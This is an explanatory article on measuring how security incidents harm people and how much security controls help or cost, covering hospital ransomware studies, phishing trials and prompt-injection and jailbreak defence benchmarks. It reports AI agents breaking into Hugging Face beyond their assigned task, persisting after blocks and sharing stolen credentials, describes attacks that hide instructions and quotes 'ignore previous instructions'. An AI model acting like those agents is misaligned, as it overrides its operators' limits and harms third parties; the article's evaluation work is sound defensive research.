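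The WannaCry findings are consistent with the American result. Ghafur and colleagues counted only deaths in emergency departments, which averaged 0.3 per trust per day. They estimated an effect of zero, with a range from −0.1 to 0.1, so deaths could have risen by a third without the study detecting it. They also call mortality a crude measure of harm because it misses complications and the effects of delayed treatment. At least 139 of the cancelled appointments were for patients with suspected cancer.

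### Harm at the hospital next door

Patients who can't use an attacked hospital go somewhere else. In May 2021, ransomware disrupted a group of four hospitals in San Diego for four weeks. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) examined 19,857 visits to two nearby emergency departments that weren't attacked. They compared the four weeks of the attack with the four weeks before and after.

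| At the two nearby departments | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment area, in minutes | 21 | 31 | 23 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

Compared with the weeks before the attack, daily visits rose by 15%, ambulance arrivals by 35%, and the number of patients who left without being seen by 128%. The median time that patients who needed admission spent in the department rose from 614 to 822 minutes.

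The study has no unexposed group, so it can't separate the attack's effect from seasonal changes or a local rise in illness. Daily visits stayed high after the attacked hospitals had recovered. Visits during the attack were only 5% higher than in those later weeks, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Ambulance arrivals are better evidence, because they were still 23% higher than in the later weeks and the attacked hospitals were known to be diverting ambulances.

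Abouk and Powell's study, which did compare hospitals, also found crowding. Nearby emergency departments had up to 7% more visits, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital ransomware attacks spike volumes at nearby EDs, study finds*. Inpatient admissions at nearby hospitals didn't change significantly (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2024). McGlave and colleagues found that neighbouring hospitals absorbed nearly all the displaced emergency visits. Attackers hit only about 4% of US hospitals between 2016 and 2021, but the attacks affected a quarter of hospital markets.

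It is harder to establish whether the crowding injured anyone. At the two San Diego departments, the median time from arrival to a brain scan for suspected strokes barely changed, from 19 minutes before the attack to 18 during it. But that measure leaves out any extra time in the ambulance. *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024) linked the attack to cardiac arrests and their outcomes at two untargeted hospitals nearby. This study also compares one place before, during and after the attack, and cardiac arrests are rare enough that a few cases can change the result.

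Across many attacks, Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in the death rate among patients already admitted to other hospitals in the same market. The estimated rise was 0.13 percentage points, with a range from −0.16 to 0.42, so a rise as large as the one at attacked hospitals is unlikely. Even a small rise could matter, because neighbouring hospitals may together treat many more patients. If they treated ten times as many, a rise of 0.1 percentage points there would mean as many extra deaths as a rise of 1 point at the attacked hospital.

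### What a study of an AI system would need

A comparable study of an AI security incident would need four things:

- a known start date
- a record of who was exposed
- a register of outcomes
- a comparable group that was not exposed

The start date of a ransomware attack is easy to find because the attackers lock the computers and demand money. But an attacker who tampers with an AI model would prefer that nobody notice. If the model gives bad advice for six weeks before its developer discovers the tampering, and researchers count those weeks as part of the period before the attack, they will underestimate the harm.

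In *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals*, Neprash, McGlave and colleagues (2022) knew of no systematic record of attacks on health care, so they built their own exposure record from a security company's data, news coverage and the breach reports that US law requires. For an AI service, the provider usually holds the only record of who used it during an incident, and outsiders rarely see it.

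The outcome register should record harm whether or not anyone suspects an attack, as Medicare claims do for deaths. It must also cover many people, because a simple difference-in-differences study would need roughly 7,000 patients in each of its four groups (exposed and unexposed, before and after) to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the death rate from 3.7% to 5%. Detecting a rise half as large would take roughly four times as many patients. Following people for longer would help find delayed harm, but the results might then include the effects of changes hospitals make after a breach.

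A comparable unexposed group may be the hardest requirement to meet, because a popular AI service often fails for all its customers at once. Gradual updates would help by leaving some customers unexposed. Suppose a vendor supplies 300 clinics with an AI tool that drafts prescriptions, and updates 100 of them each week in random order. An attacker has altered the update so that the tool sometimes doubles a dose, and the vendor discovers this after the first week. The 200 clinics not yet updated would be an excellent comparison group, and hospital records would show whether overdoses were more common among patients of the first 100.

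### Outages and a national ban

No published study appears to meet all four conditions and measure harm to people from an AI security incident or an AI service outage. Outages would be a good place to start because many have known dates. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026) reports that days with major disruption across four AI apps rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. A day counted if an app received more than ten times its usual number of user complaints.

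The closest studies concern financial markets. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* describes a study by Lin Pengkai, Cheng Qiang and Zhao Yue of eight ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023. Trading volume fell by about 10% relative to its average, and fell more for companies that had released news that day, when investors had more reason to ask ChatGPT for help. The dates and trading data are excellent, but the researchers couldn't see which investors used ChatGPT, and a missed trade isn't necessarily a loss.

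Later studies use more outages. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) uses 21 full ChatGPT outages to study whether AI leads small investors to trade alike. A paper by Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic, summarised in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026), adds outages of Claude and Gemini and examines how share prices react to news.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) is closer to ordinary users' experience. In it, knowledge workers kept diaries while going without language models for four days. Diaries can show which tasks people found difficult, but not how much an unplanned outage would harm a whole population.

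Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 had a clear start date, and people in other countries, who weren't exposed to it, could serve as a comparison group. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that novice software developers' productivity in Italy fell by 15.2% and hadn't fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. More experienced developers showed no significant change. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a similar study of 36,000 users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, which also found no overall change among experienced developers.

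According to the review, some developers in that study may never have used ChatGPT, and others may have got around the ban with a VPN, which disguises a user's location. Both would make the measured effect too small. If only a quarter of the developers counted as exposed had lost a tool they used, a 4% fall in the group's average output would mean a 16% fall for that quarter.

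## How can anyone tell that a security control reduces harm?

The most direct test would be to give the control to some people, withhold it from others, and compare their losses. Companies rarely do this. They usually attack the protected system themselves and report how many attacks succeed, which is faster and cheaper but doesn't measure harm.

### Why a lower attack success rate may not mean less harm

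Suppose criminals try 10,000 times a year to trick an online retailer's AI agents into issuing refunds. Of these attempts, 4% succeed, and a quarter of the successes cost someone money, $2,000 on average. The retailer then installs a filter that halves the success rate.

| | Attempts | Success rate | Successes that cause a loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10,000 | 4% | 25% | $200,000 |
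| Filter, nothing else changes | 10,000 | 2% | 25% | $100,000 |
| Filter, attackers try twice as often | 20,000 | 2% | 25% | $200,000 |
| Filter stops only attacks that would have cost nothing | 10,000 | 2% | 50% | $200,000 |

The attack success rate is the same in the last three rows, but the filter reduces losses in only one of them. The third row is plausible because software can send a second batch of attacks for almost nothing. The fourth could happen if the filter catches pranksters who want the agent to swear but misses criminals who want refunds.

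Attackers may also go elsewhere. If half of the 10,000 attempts move to a competitor and 6% of those succeed against its agents, the retailer loses $50,000 and the competitor loses an extra $150,000. The filter succeeds for the retailer, but the total loss from these attempts is still $200,000.

Success rates can also understate a control's benefit. The filter halves the success rate, which cuts the criminals' average earnings per attempt from $20 to $10. If each attempt costs them $15 in labour and stolen accounts, the filter makes the attacks unprofitable and they may give up, which would eliminate the victims' losses rather than halve them.

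### Five kinds of evidence

The table ranks the main kinds of evidence by how directly they bear on harm, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Test with a fixed list of attacks | Whether the control stops known attacks | Whether it stops new ones |
| Test by attackers who adapt | Whether a determined attacker can beat the control | How often real attackers will try, and what they will gain |
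| Replay of a past incident | Whether the control would have flagged actions that did harm | What the attacker would have done next |
| Comparison before and after deployment | Whether real losses fell | Whether the control was the reason |
| Randomised trial in the field | The control's average effect on whatever outcome the trial measures | Effects on very rare harms, or on people outside the trial |

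The ranking has exceptions. An adaptive test usually predicts better than a replay whether a control will withstand its next attacker, and a careful comparison before and after deployment is better evidence than a trial with 50 participants. Even a well-randomised trial relies on a surrogate for harm if it measures only clicks or blocked messages.

### What zero successful attacks means

With a fixed test, a developer can run the same 300 attacks after every software update and see at once whether an old weakness has returned. But even if all 300 attacks fail, the true success rate may be above zero.

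If each attack independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is reasonably consistent with such a result, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This gives the rule of three, which states that if none of *n* independent trials succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/*n*.

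If 300 attacks all fail, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 1%. For a system that receives a million similar attacks a year, up to 10,000 successful ones would be consistent with that result. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the developer would need 300,000 independent attacks without a success.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies a related statistical guarantee to a model that screens requests. The method searches for instructions that let the model pass as many harmless requests as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks below a limit the developer chooses. The guarantee is more informative than a success rate alone because it accounts for the size of the test.

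Both calculations assume that the test attacks resemble the ones the system will face, but they often don't. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gandalf the Red* that many attacks in public test sets don't adapt to the defence and are already easily blocked by model providers, so defences tested on them look better than they are.

The test attacks may also not be independent. If the 300 attacks are 30 rewordings of each of ten tricks, and all the rewordings of a trick tend to fail together, the test is closer to ten trials than 300, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 26%.

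### Attackers who adapt

The rule of three is even less reliable when attackers learn from failure. The rule assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but an attacker who sees a refusal can change the wording, split the request into parts or hide it in another language. Once one version works, the attacker can reuse it and sell it to others. The success rate could then go from almost zero to almost 100% overnight, with no change to the system.

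Someone who tries 300 random keys in a lock learns how well it resists random keys. A burglar who takes the lock home and studies it has a different chance of opening it, and the tester can't learn that chance by trying more random keys.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) retested 12 published defences and found that stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, could get past them.

Repeated attempts make an attacker more likely to succeed, even if the attacker learns nothing from them. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Pfister and colleagues therefore count attackers instead of attempts. Their main measure of security is the share of attackers who never succeed, which is more relevant when one success is enough to steal a customer list.

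If an adaptive test produces a working attack, that proves the control can fail, but a month without one shows only that this team, with its skills and budget, didn't find one. Adaptive tests can also exaggerate the danger, because professional testers may spend weeks on a system that ordinary criminals would abandon after an hour, and may know more about its defences than any outsider could.

### Replaying the Hugging Face intrusion

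After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company tested whether the safeguards in its commercial products would have made a difference. The agents had been working without several of these safeguards, including the usual system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and "auto-review". In auto-review, a second model checks actions that need extra permissions before the agent carries them out, and either blocks a risky action or asks the user to confirm it.

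OpenAI ran auto-review on a set of recorded agent runs from the incident and reports that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The company also built a new evaluation of how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises infrastructure outside its assigned task. This tendency could fall more than 100-fold under production settings. OpenAI attributes the fall to ChatGPT's settings in one passage of its report and to the settings of Codex, its coding agent, in another, so it's unclear whether one product's settings or both produced it.

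These results are encouraging, but they come from the company's own tests, run after the event. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't give the number of runs or the rate of false flags alongside the results. It also doesn't give the rates behind the 100-fold fall, which could be from 50% to 0.5% or from 1% to 0.01%. The outside investigation didn't fill these gaps because, as Wijk and colleagues explain, confirming the claims in OpenAI's report was beyond its scope.

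The missing rate of false flags matters because the agents' task in ExploitGym is to hack software. A reviewer that flagged every hacking action would catch all the dangerous ones, but it would also stop the agents from doing that task.

Hindsight can also make a control look more effective than it is. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company used lessons from the investigation to make its monitoring better at catching the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on this incident is weaker evidence that it would catch a new one.

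A replay also can't show what the agents would have done after a block, because the recorded actions are fixed. The real agents were unusually persistent and had already found a new way out after OpenAI closed an earlier one. A flag prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, and in June, responders investigated an alert about the agents but let the run continue.

It is also unclear how much damage the agents would have done if they had been 100 times less likely to break out. About 700 agents joined the attack, so dividing by 100 leaves seven. Those seven might never have found one another, in which case the harm could have fallen by much more than 100-fold. But one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the rest. If that agent had been among the seven, most of the harm might still have happened.

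A later OpenAI test seems to address some of these doubts. noze's article *GPT-6 Astra*, about the model OpenAI released in September 2026, describes a test of whether a model exceeds its assigned scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.2% without production safeguards, and Astra scored 0.0%. OpenAI also wrote that Astra never tried to get around a refusal by auto-review, even when the company had deliberately made this possible.

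That is relevant to what agents do after a block, which a replay can't test. But Astra isn't the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, and comparing two models can't isolate the safeguards' effect. By the rule of three, a score of zero from 100 independent runs would also be consistent with a true rate of up to 3%.

The tests indicate that production safeguards would likely have made the intrusion smaller, but not by how much. They provide less evidence about future agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

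### Before and after deployment

A company can compare its losses before and after it deploys a control. This measures harm, but many other things may have changed at the same time. Companies often install controls just after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably have been better even without the control. If the control includes better monitoring, recorded incidents may rise even when actual incidents fall, because staff detect a larger share of them.

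A study of phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords or install malicious software, shows how large these errors can be. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed ten simulated phishing emails sent to staff at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Of those who received an email about vacation policy, 30.8% clicked its link, compared with only 1.85% for an email about a problem with a login account.

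If a hospital sent the vacation email in January, trained its staff, and sent the login email in February, clicks would fall by about 94% even if the training were useless. Ho and colleagues note that some earlier studies that found large benefits had no untrained group, so easier-to-spot emails might explain part of the improvement. A control group that receives the same emails at the same time removes this problem.

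### A field trial of phishing training

UC San Diego Health ran such a trial for eight months in 2023. It randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups of roughly equal size and sent every employee one simulated phishing email a month. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, either static or interactive, with advice that was either general or specific to that email. In the fifth group, anyone who clicked saw an ordinary error message instead.

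The hospital also divided each group into four subgroups that received the emails in different orders, so comparisons between trained and untrained staff didn't depend on which emails came first. Each group had between 3,700 and 3,950 people, more than the roughly 2,700 the researchers had calculated they needed for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points.

The training helped a little. Across the ten emails, the average failure rate was about 12% for trained employees and 14% for untrained employees, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. After adjustment for the type of email and other factors, trained employees' odds of clicking were 9.5% lower (95% range: 5% to 14%).

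The effect is probably real, but too small to protect the hospital. Suppose an attacker sends an average phishing email to 20 employees and needs only one to click. If their decisions are independent, the attacker has about a 95% chance of success when nobody has been trained and a 92% chance when everybody has.

Eight months of testing also showed that far more employees clicked at some point than a single test would have shown. The share who had clicked at least once rose from 9.7% in the first month to 56% by the eighth, and hundreds of those who failed the last test had passed all seven earlier ones.

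The trial helps explain why training looks better in the laboratory. Volunteers in one earlier laboratory study spent 15 minutes on their training. At the hospital, more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Security tools for AI may have the same problem. A warning that an agent is about to send money might protect attentive test participants but not an office worker who approves 50 such requests a day.

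In the trial, employees who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who were given one but didn't finish it. Employees chose whether to finish, however, so randomisation doesn't rule out that those who did were more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues think the content itself may have helped, because completing a static session had no such benefit. A further trial could test this by requiring a randomly chosen group of employees to finish.

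The outcome was also only a surrogate for harm. The hospital arranged for the simulated emails to get past its filters, and nobody lost a password or a patient record by clicking on them. The trial is a good model because of its random assignment, its untrained group and its length, but to measure harm it would also have needed to track stolen accounts, fraudulent payments or disrupted care.

### Randomised trials of controls on AI

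Comparable trials of controls on AI systems are hard to find. Pfister and colleagues, who work at the AI security company Lakera, ran one in an online game in October and November 2024. Players tried to trick a language model into revealing a password, and those who succeeded moved on to a level with a different defence. The researchers randomly assigned the 15,448 players to one of three language models and one of three applications: a general chatbot, a text summariser or a chatbot restricted to certain topics. They also randomised the order of the three intermediate defences: a filter for forbidden words, a second model that checked for malicious behaviour, and a stricter set of instructions.

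Narrower applications were harder to attack. With GPT-4o-mini, players completed an average of 1.50 levels against the general chatbot and 1.01 against the summariser. Players were assigned at random, so differences in their skill are unlikely to explain this.

Some of the other findings lack this advantage. Of the players who reached the final level, which combined all three defences, only 2.9% to 6.4% beat it, depending on the application. But because that level always came last, players had more practice by then and may also have been more tired.

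The team also resubmitted players' last prompts to each intermediate defence and found that only 14.5% were blocked by all three. The defences caught different attacks, which is a good reason to combine them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also concludes that current techniques for managing AI risks all have flaws but protect much better when combined in layers.

In an analysis of recorded games, ending a session after three suspicious prompts would have stopped 75% of the attacks that got past every defence. But a replay can't show how attackers would respond to being cut off, and a real attacker might open another account.

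The players were people who adapted to each defence, which makes the study much more realistic than a test that uses a fixed list of attacks. But they risked nothing and gained only access to the next level. The study also treats every successful attack as equally severe, which is reasonable for a game with one password but not for a company, where one attack might expose a lunch menu and another the payroll.

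A field trial that measures harm would have to be very large. Suppose one in 1,000 business customers of an AI agent loses money to prompt injection each year, and a new filter halves that risk. The developer would need about 47,000 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference after a year. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) recommends that researchers make such calculations before any trial and publicly register which outcomes they will measure. Registration would stop a developer who finds no change in losses from announcing a fall in blocked messages instead.

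A staggered rollout in random order, like the one for the hypothetical update to the clinics' prescribing tool, would eventually give every customer the filter.

Researchers also need to choose what to randomise. If they assign individual customers, attackers may move from protected customers to unprotected ones. Suppose two equal groups would each have lost $1 million without the filter, but attackers shift their efforts so that the protected group loses $500,000 and the other loses $1.5 million. The filter would appear to cut losses by two thirds, although total losses haven't changed. Assigning whole industries or countries would reduce this error, because attackers who specialise in one industry or language can't switch as easily. But it would leave far fewer units to compare, and a developer that serves only one industry might have just one unit.

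## What do security controls cost in performance?

Measuring how much a control reduces performance is easier than measuring its benefit, because harmless requests are plentiful and researchers don't have to wait for an attack. In published tests, the reduction ranges from almost nothing to failure on every task the system was supposed to do. Some of this variation comes from real differences between controls, but much of it depends on which tasks researchers choose and what they compare the results with.

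### The same system, with and without the control

The basic experiment is to give a system the same harmless tasks with and without the control. Researchers compare how many tasks it completes, how many it wrongly refuses, how long it takes, how many tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes) it uses, and what those tokens cost. A control can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, if a second model has to approve every step, the system may complete just as many tasks at twice the price.

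*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) counts tokens instead of seconds or dollars because prices change and a provider's traffic limits can inflate delays.

Measuring how much a control reduces performance requires keeping everything else the same. An earlier version of Bhowmik's study attributed a 4.4 percentage point drop in an agent's accuracy to one defence, but the protected and unprotected agents had used different models to answer. When Bhowmik tested the protected agent's model without any defence, changing the model accounted for 2.9 of the 4.4 points. The remaining 1.5 points could have been due to chance.

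Results also vary from run to run, even when nothing has changed. One defence in the study never blocked anything, yet the agent's accuracy in one conversation was 9 points higher with it than without it. A difference of a few points in a small test is therefore weak evidence that a defence affects performance, unless repeated runs also show it.

### Agents on ordinary office tasks

The most common test for AI agents is AgentDojo, a simulated environment that covers banking, Slack messages, travel and office work. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying the bill described in a file, and 629 security cases, which combine an ordinary task with an attacker's instruction hidden in something the agent reads. The ordinary tasks measure benign utility, and the security cases measure utility under attack and the attack success rate.

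In *AgentSys*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used AgentDojo to compare their defence with ten others. The table shows some of the results, all with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

| Defence | How it works | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as untrusted | 59.9% | 45.4% | 35.2% |
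| ProtectAI | Filters outside text with a small classifier | 40.6% | 24.0% | 6.8% |
| PIGuard | Filters outside text with a small classifier | 43.3% | 16.4% | 0.9% |
| Progent | Limits which tools the agent may use | 63.4% | 47.0% | 7.2% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan before reading outside text | 30.0% | 33.4% | 0.0% |
| AgentSys | Keeps outside text away from the main agent | 64.4% | 52.9% | 0.8% |

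CaMeL stopped every attack but completed less than half as many ordinary tasks as the unprotected agent. It turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside material, so a hidden instruction can't add a step. This also stops the agent from adding steps the user would have wanted.

This comparison comes from the developers of a rival system, who ran CaMeL from its published code and had no obvious incentive to find its best settings. The small model may also have hurt CaMeL, which depends on a model to write a correct program at the start. Another paper, co-written by all four AgentSys authors, describes CaMeL's utility on AgentDojo as high. The 30% was measured with GPT-4o-mini and therefore may not hold for better models.

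AgentSys gives outside material to a temporary worker agent, which returns only the fields the main agent asked for, such as a name and an email address. Wen and colleagues write that this slightly improves performance on ordinary tasks. The improvement is 0.8 percentage points, or less than one task in 97, so it is safer to conclude that AgentSys did not measurably reduce performance on this test.

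The third column of figures shows whether an attack leaked data or moved money, but stopping the agent's work may be enough for an attacker. With MELON, another defence in the comparison, only 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 57.6% of ordinary tasks. Under attack, it completed 17.4%, compared with 48.3% for the agent with no defence. A competitor could disable a company's MELON-protected agent just by triggering the defence.

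### Tasks that agents can't plan in advance

AgentDojo favours defences that make the agent stick to a plan, because the agent can work out how to do most of the tasks in advance. For example, to pay a bill in a file, it reads the file and then sends the money. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way.

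Li and colleagues' own test, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks and 560 security cases in shopping, software projects and daily life. The average task takes 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Every task requires the agent to replan and to follow a harmless instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. Li and colleagues tested ten defences. The table covers eight of them and an agent with no defence, all with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

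| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Spotlighting | 55% | 52% | 28% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60% | 21% | 27% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 27% | 1% |
| PIGuard | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| Tool Filter | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| Progent | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| ProtectAI | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The defences that left the agent useful let more than a quarter of the attacks through, and those that blocked nearly all attacks also kept the agent from doing most of its work. With CaMeL, the agent completed no tasks on any of the four models in the main comparison.

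The defences failed in different ways. ProtectAI and PIGuard often mistook helpful instructions for attacks. Tool Filter chooses the agent's tools at the start, so it might remove email from a shopping task and leave the agent stuck when the shop emails a login code. Progent adjusts permissions while the agent works, but it made more mistakes when it had more tools to manage, and these accumulated until it had blocked almost everything useful. PromptGuard 2 did no harm until an attack came, but then it discarded the whole web page or message containing the attack, along with the information the agent needed.

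Meta SecAlign, which isn't in the table, is a version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B that its developers trained to ignore injected instructions. It completed 55% of ordinary tasks, which involve no attacker, and let 9% of attacks succeed, the best balance in the study. The original Llama model completed only 10% of the ordinary tasks. Resistance to attacks can hardly explain such a large improvement, so the training probably changed something else as well.

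Li and colleagues helped build PIGuard and DRIFT, and both did badly, so there is little sign that they designed the test to favour their own work. However, CaMeL's score of zero follows almost directly from including only tasks that need replanning. A company whose agent pays routine invoices would probably lose much less performance by using CaMeL. The test is also small, with each task worth 1.7 points, so PromptGuard 2's apparent gain over no defence amounts to four tasks.

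The setup also excluded user confirmation, which could reduce the performance loss. Agents kept stopping to ask for it, so Li and colleagues told them to finish without it. In practice, a strict defence could let a person decide whether an unexpected step is acceptable, which would let agents finish some tasks they would otherwise fail but take up that person's time.

Other defences have the same difficulty with changing plans. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 41 papers on defences and concluded that 34 of the defences can't handle tasks where the agent must act on what it finds. They also found that 33 need extra computation, 18 of them because they rely on another language model. In their own tests, defences that monitor the agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run as the unprotected agent.

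### What a combined score hides

Some researchers combine security and utility into one number, as the agent benchmark ASB does. A simple version multiplies the share of ordinary tasks completed by the share of attacks that fail:

combined score = benign utility × (1 − attack success rate)

For the AgentDojo results above, this gives Spotlighting a score of 38.8% (0.599 × 0.648) and ProtectAI 37.9% (0.406 × 0.932). The scores are almost equal, but attackers succeeded five times as often against Spotlighting, and ProtectAI completed about a third fewer tasks. A company that uses an agent to summarise public news would probably prefer Spotlighting, but one that lets an agent make bank transfers shouldn't treat the two as interchangeable.

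The score can also rank a defence below having no defence. The unprotected agent scores 44.1% and PIGuard scores 43.0%, even though PIGuard cut successful attacks from 31% to under 1%.

Whether the agent is better with or without PIGuard depends on how often attacks occur and how much a successful one costs, and multiplying the two percentages leaves out both. Suppose a completed task is worth $5 and a successful attack costs $2,000. If one task in 1,000 is attacked, the agent earns about $2.56 per task without PIGuard and about $2.15 with it. If one in 100 is attacked, the agent loses about $2.95 per task without PIGuard but still earns about $2.00 with it.

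### Accuracy in health and law

Chatbots have a similar problem with defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 such defences on six small open models in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*. They measured accuracy on questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, including about 900 on health and 1,300 on law. They also counted how often each model fully refused harmless prompts from real users and how often it complied with unsafe ones. The table gives some results for Llama 3.1 8B.

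| Defence | Health accuracy | Law accuracy | Maths accuracy | Ordinary prompts refused | Unsafe prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 31% | 48% | 1.6% | 7.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 53% | 31% | 48% | 42.9% | 7.0% |
| Llama Guard | 15% | 9% | 48% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| Self-Defend | 14% | 30% | 47% | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| Intention Analysis | 18% | 20% | 11% | 9.1% | 2.0% |
| SmoothLLM | 51% | 31% | 38% | 1.6% | 7.0% |

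Llama Guard, a separate model that checks answers before the user sees them, raised refusals on ordinary prompts by about one percentage point and left maths accuracy unchanged. But accuracy on health questions fell from 53% to 15%, a drop that testing only everyday conversation would not have revealed.

The size of the fall suggests that the system often gave no usable answer. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so Llama Guard's 9% in law is no better than random guessing, which would score roughly 10%. A checker for dangerous content may react to questions about drugs or crimes, which are common in health and law and rare in maths.

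The perplexity filter rejects prompts whose wording a language model finds improbable, which helps against attacks that contain strings of machine-generated nonsense. It let exam questions through untouched but refused 43–45% of ordinary prompts across the six models, perhaps because people's everyday messages are often short and oddly phrased. Zhang and colleagues recommend this kind of filter as often the safest default for general-purpose assistants because it preserves accuracy and takes little compute, but the refusal rates they report are a strong reason not to follow that advice.

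Self-Defend, which has the model examine a request before answering, was the best at rejecting unsafe prompts. It reduced the share of unsafe prompts that Mistral 7B accepted from 28% to 1%, but it also raised the share of ordinary prompts the model refused from 2% to 68%. Much of its success therefore came from refusing most prompts, whether or not they were unsafe.

SmoothLLM, which processes several altered copies of each prompt, hardly affected performance in health or law, but it raised Llama's delay and energy use by more than 400%. The models tested are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may perform better with the same defences. The study is more useful for showing that the effects vary by subject than for estimating their size in current products.

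### Harmless conversations and stacked defences

Developers often combine defences in layers. Bhowmik tested whether the performance losses add up in agents that store memories of past conversations, where an attacker may try to plant a false memory that the agent later treats as fact. The study used five conversations, all harmless, with 255 questions about their contents, and ran each condition three times.

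The first defence looked for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and the second blocked text that didn't come from the user. The third used a model to check whether each message looked suspicious before the agent stored anything from it. The fourth, a reranker, used a model to check whether each memory the agent retrieved should be trusted.

| Defence | Wrongly blocked | Change in accuracy, in points (95% range) | Extra tokens |
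|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase filter | 0 of 2,250 messages | +0.7 (includes zero) | 0% |
| Source check | 0 of 2,250 messages | +0.8 (includes zero) | 0% |
| Suspicion check | 9 of 2,250 messages | +4.7 (0.4 to 9.1) | 1.5% |
| Reranker | 169 of 7,650 memories | +0.6 (−2.6 to 3.8) | 3.0% |
| All four | 9 messages and 101 memories | +4.7 (0.1 to 9.4) | 4.5% |

The extra token use added up as expected, but accuracy didn't fall. Bhowmik is right not to count the 4.7-point gains as benefits, because blocking a message changes which memories the agent forms afterwards, and accuracy can differ by several points between separately built memories even without a defence. The source check couldn't have blocked anything, because the conversations contained no information about where the text came from.

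The reranker did more damage than is apparent from its accuracy. It withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. An outside annotator reviewed 50 of the dropped memories and judged only two of the decisions justified. In 26 cases the dropped memory was relevant to the question, although the answer changed from right to wrong in only three of those. The agent usually had enough other memories to answer anyway, but it might not on a task that depends on a single memory, such as a customer's nut allergy.

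The result on stacking applies to defences that rarely block anything. If four filters each wrongly blocked 1% of harmless requests, and their mistakes were independent, together they would block 3.9% of those requests (1 − 0.99⁴). They would block less if they often made the same mistakes. Bhowmik's filters blocked so few messages that the study couldn't detect either pattern, and it could easily have missed an accuracy loss of one or two points.

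### Anthropic's classifiers on real traffic

Figures from real products are much lower than most figures from tests. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company trains the classifiers on artificial conversations generated from written rules about what Claude may and may not help with.

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. But it also raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. For the 2026 version, the company reports a refusal rate of 0.05% and about 1% extra computing.

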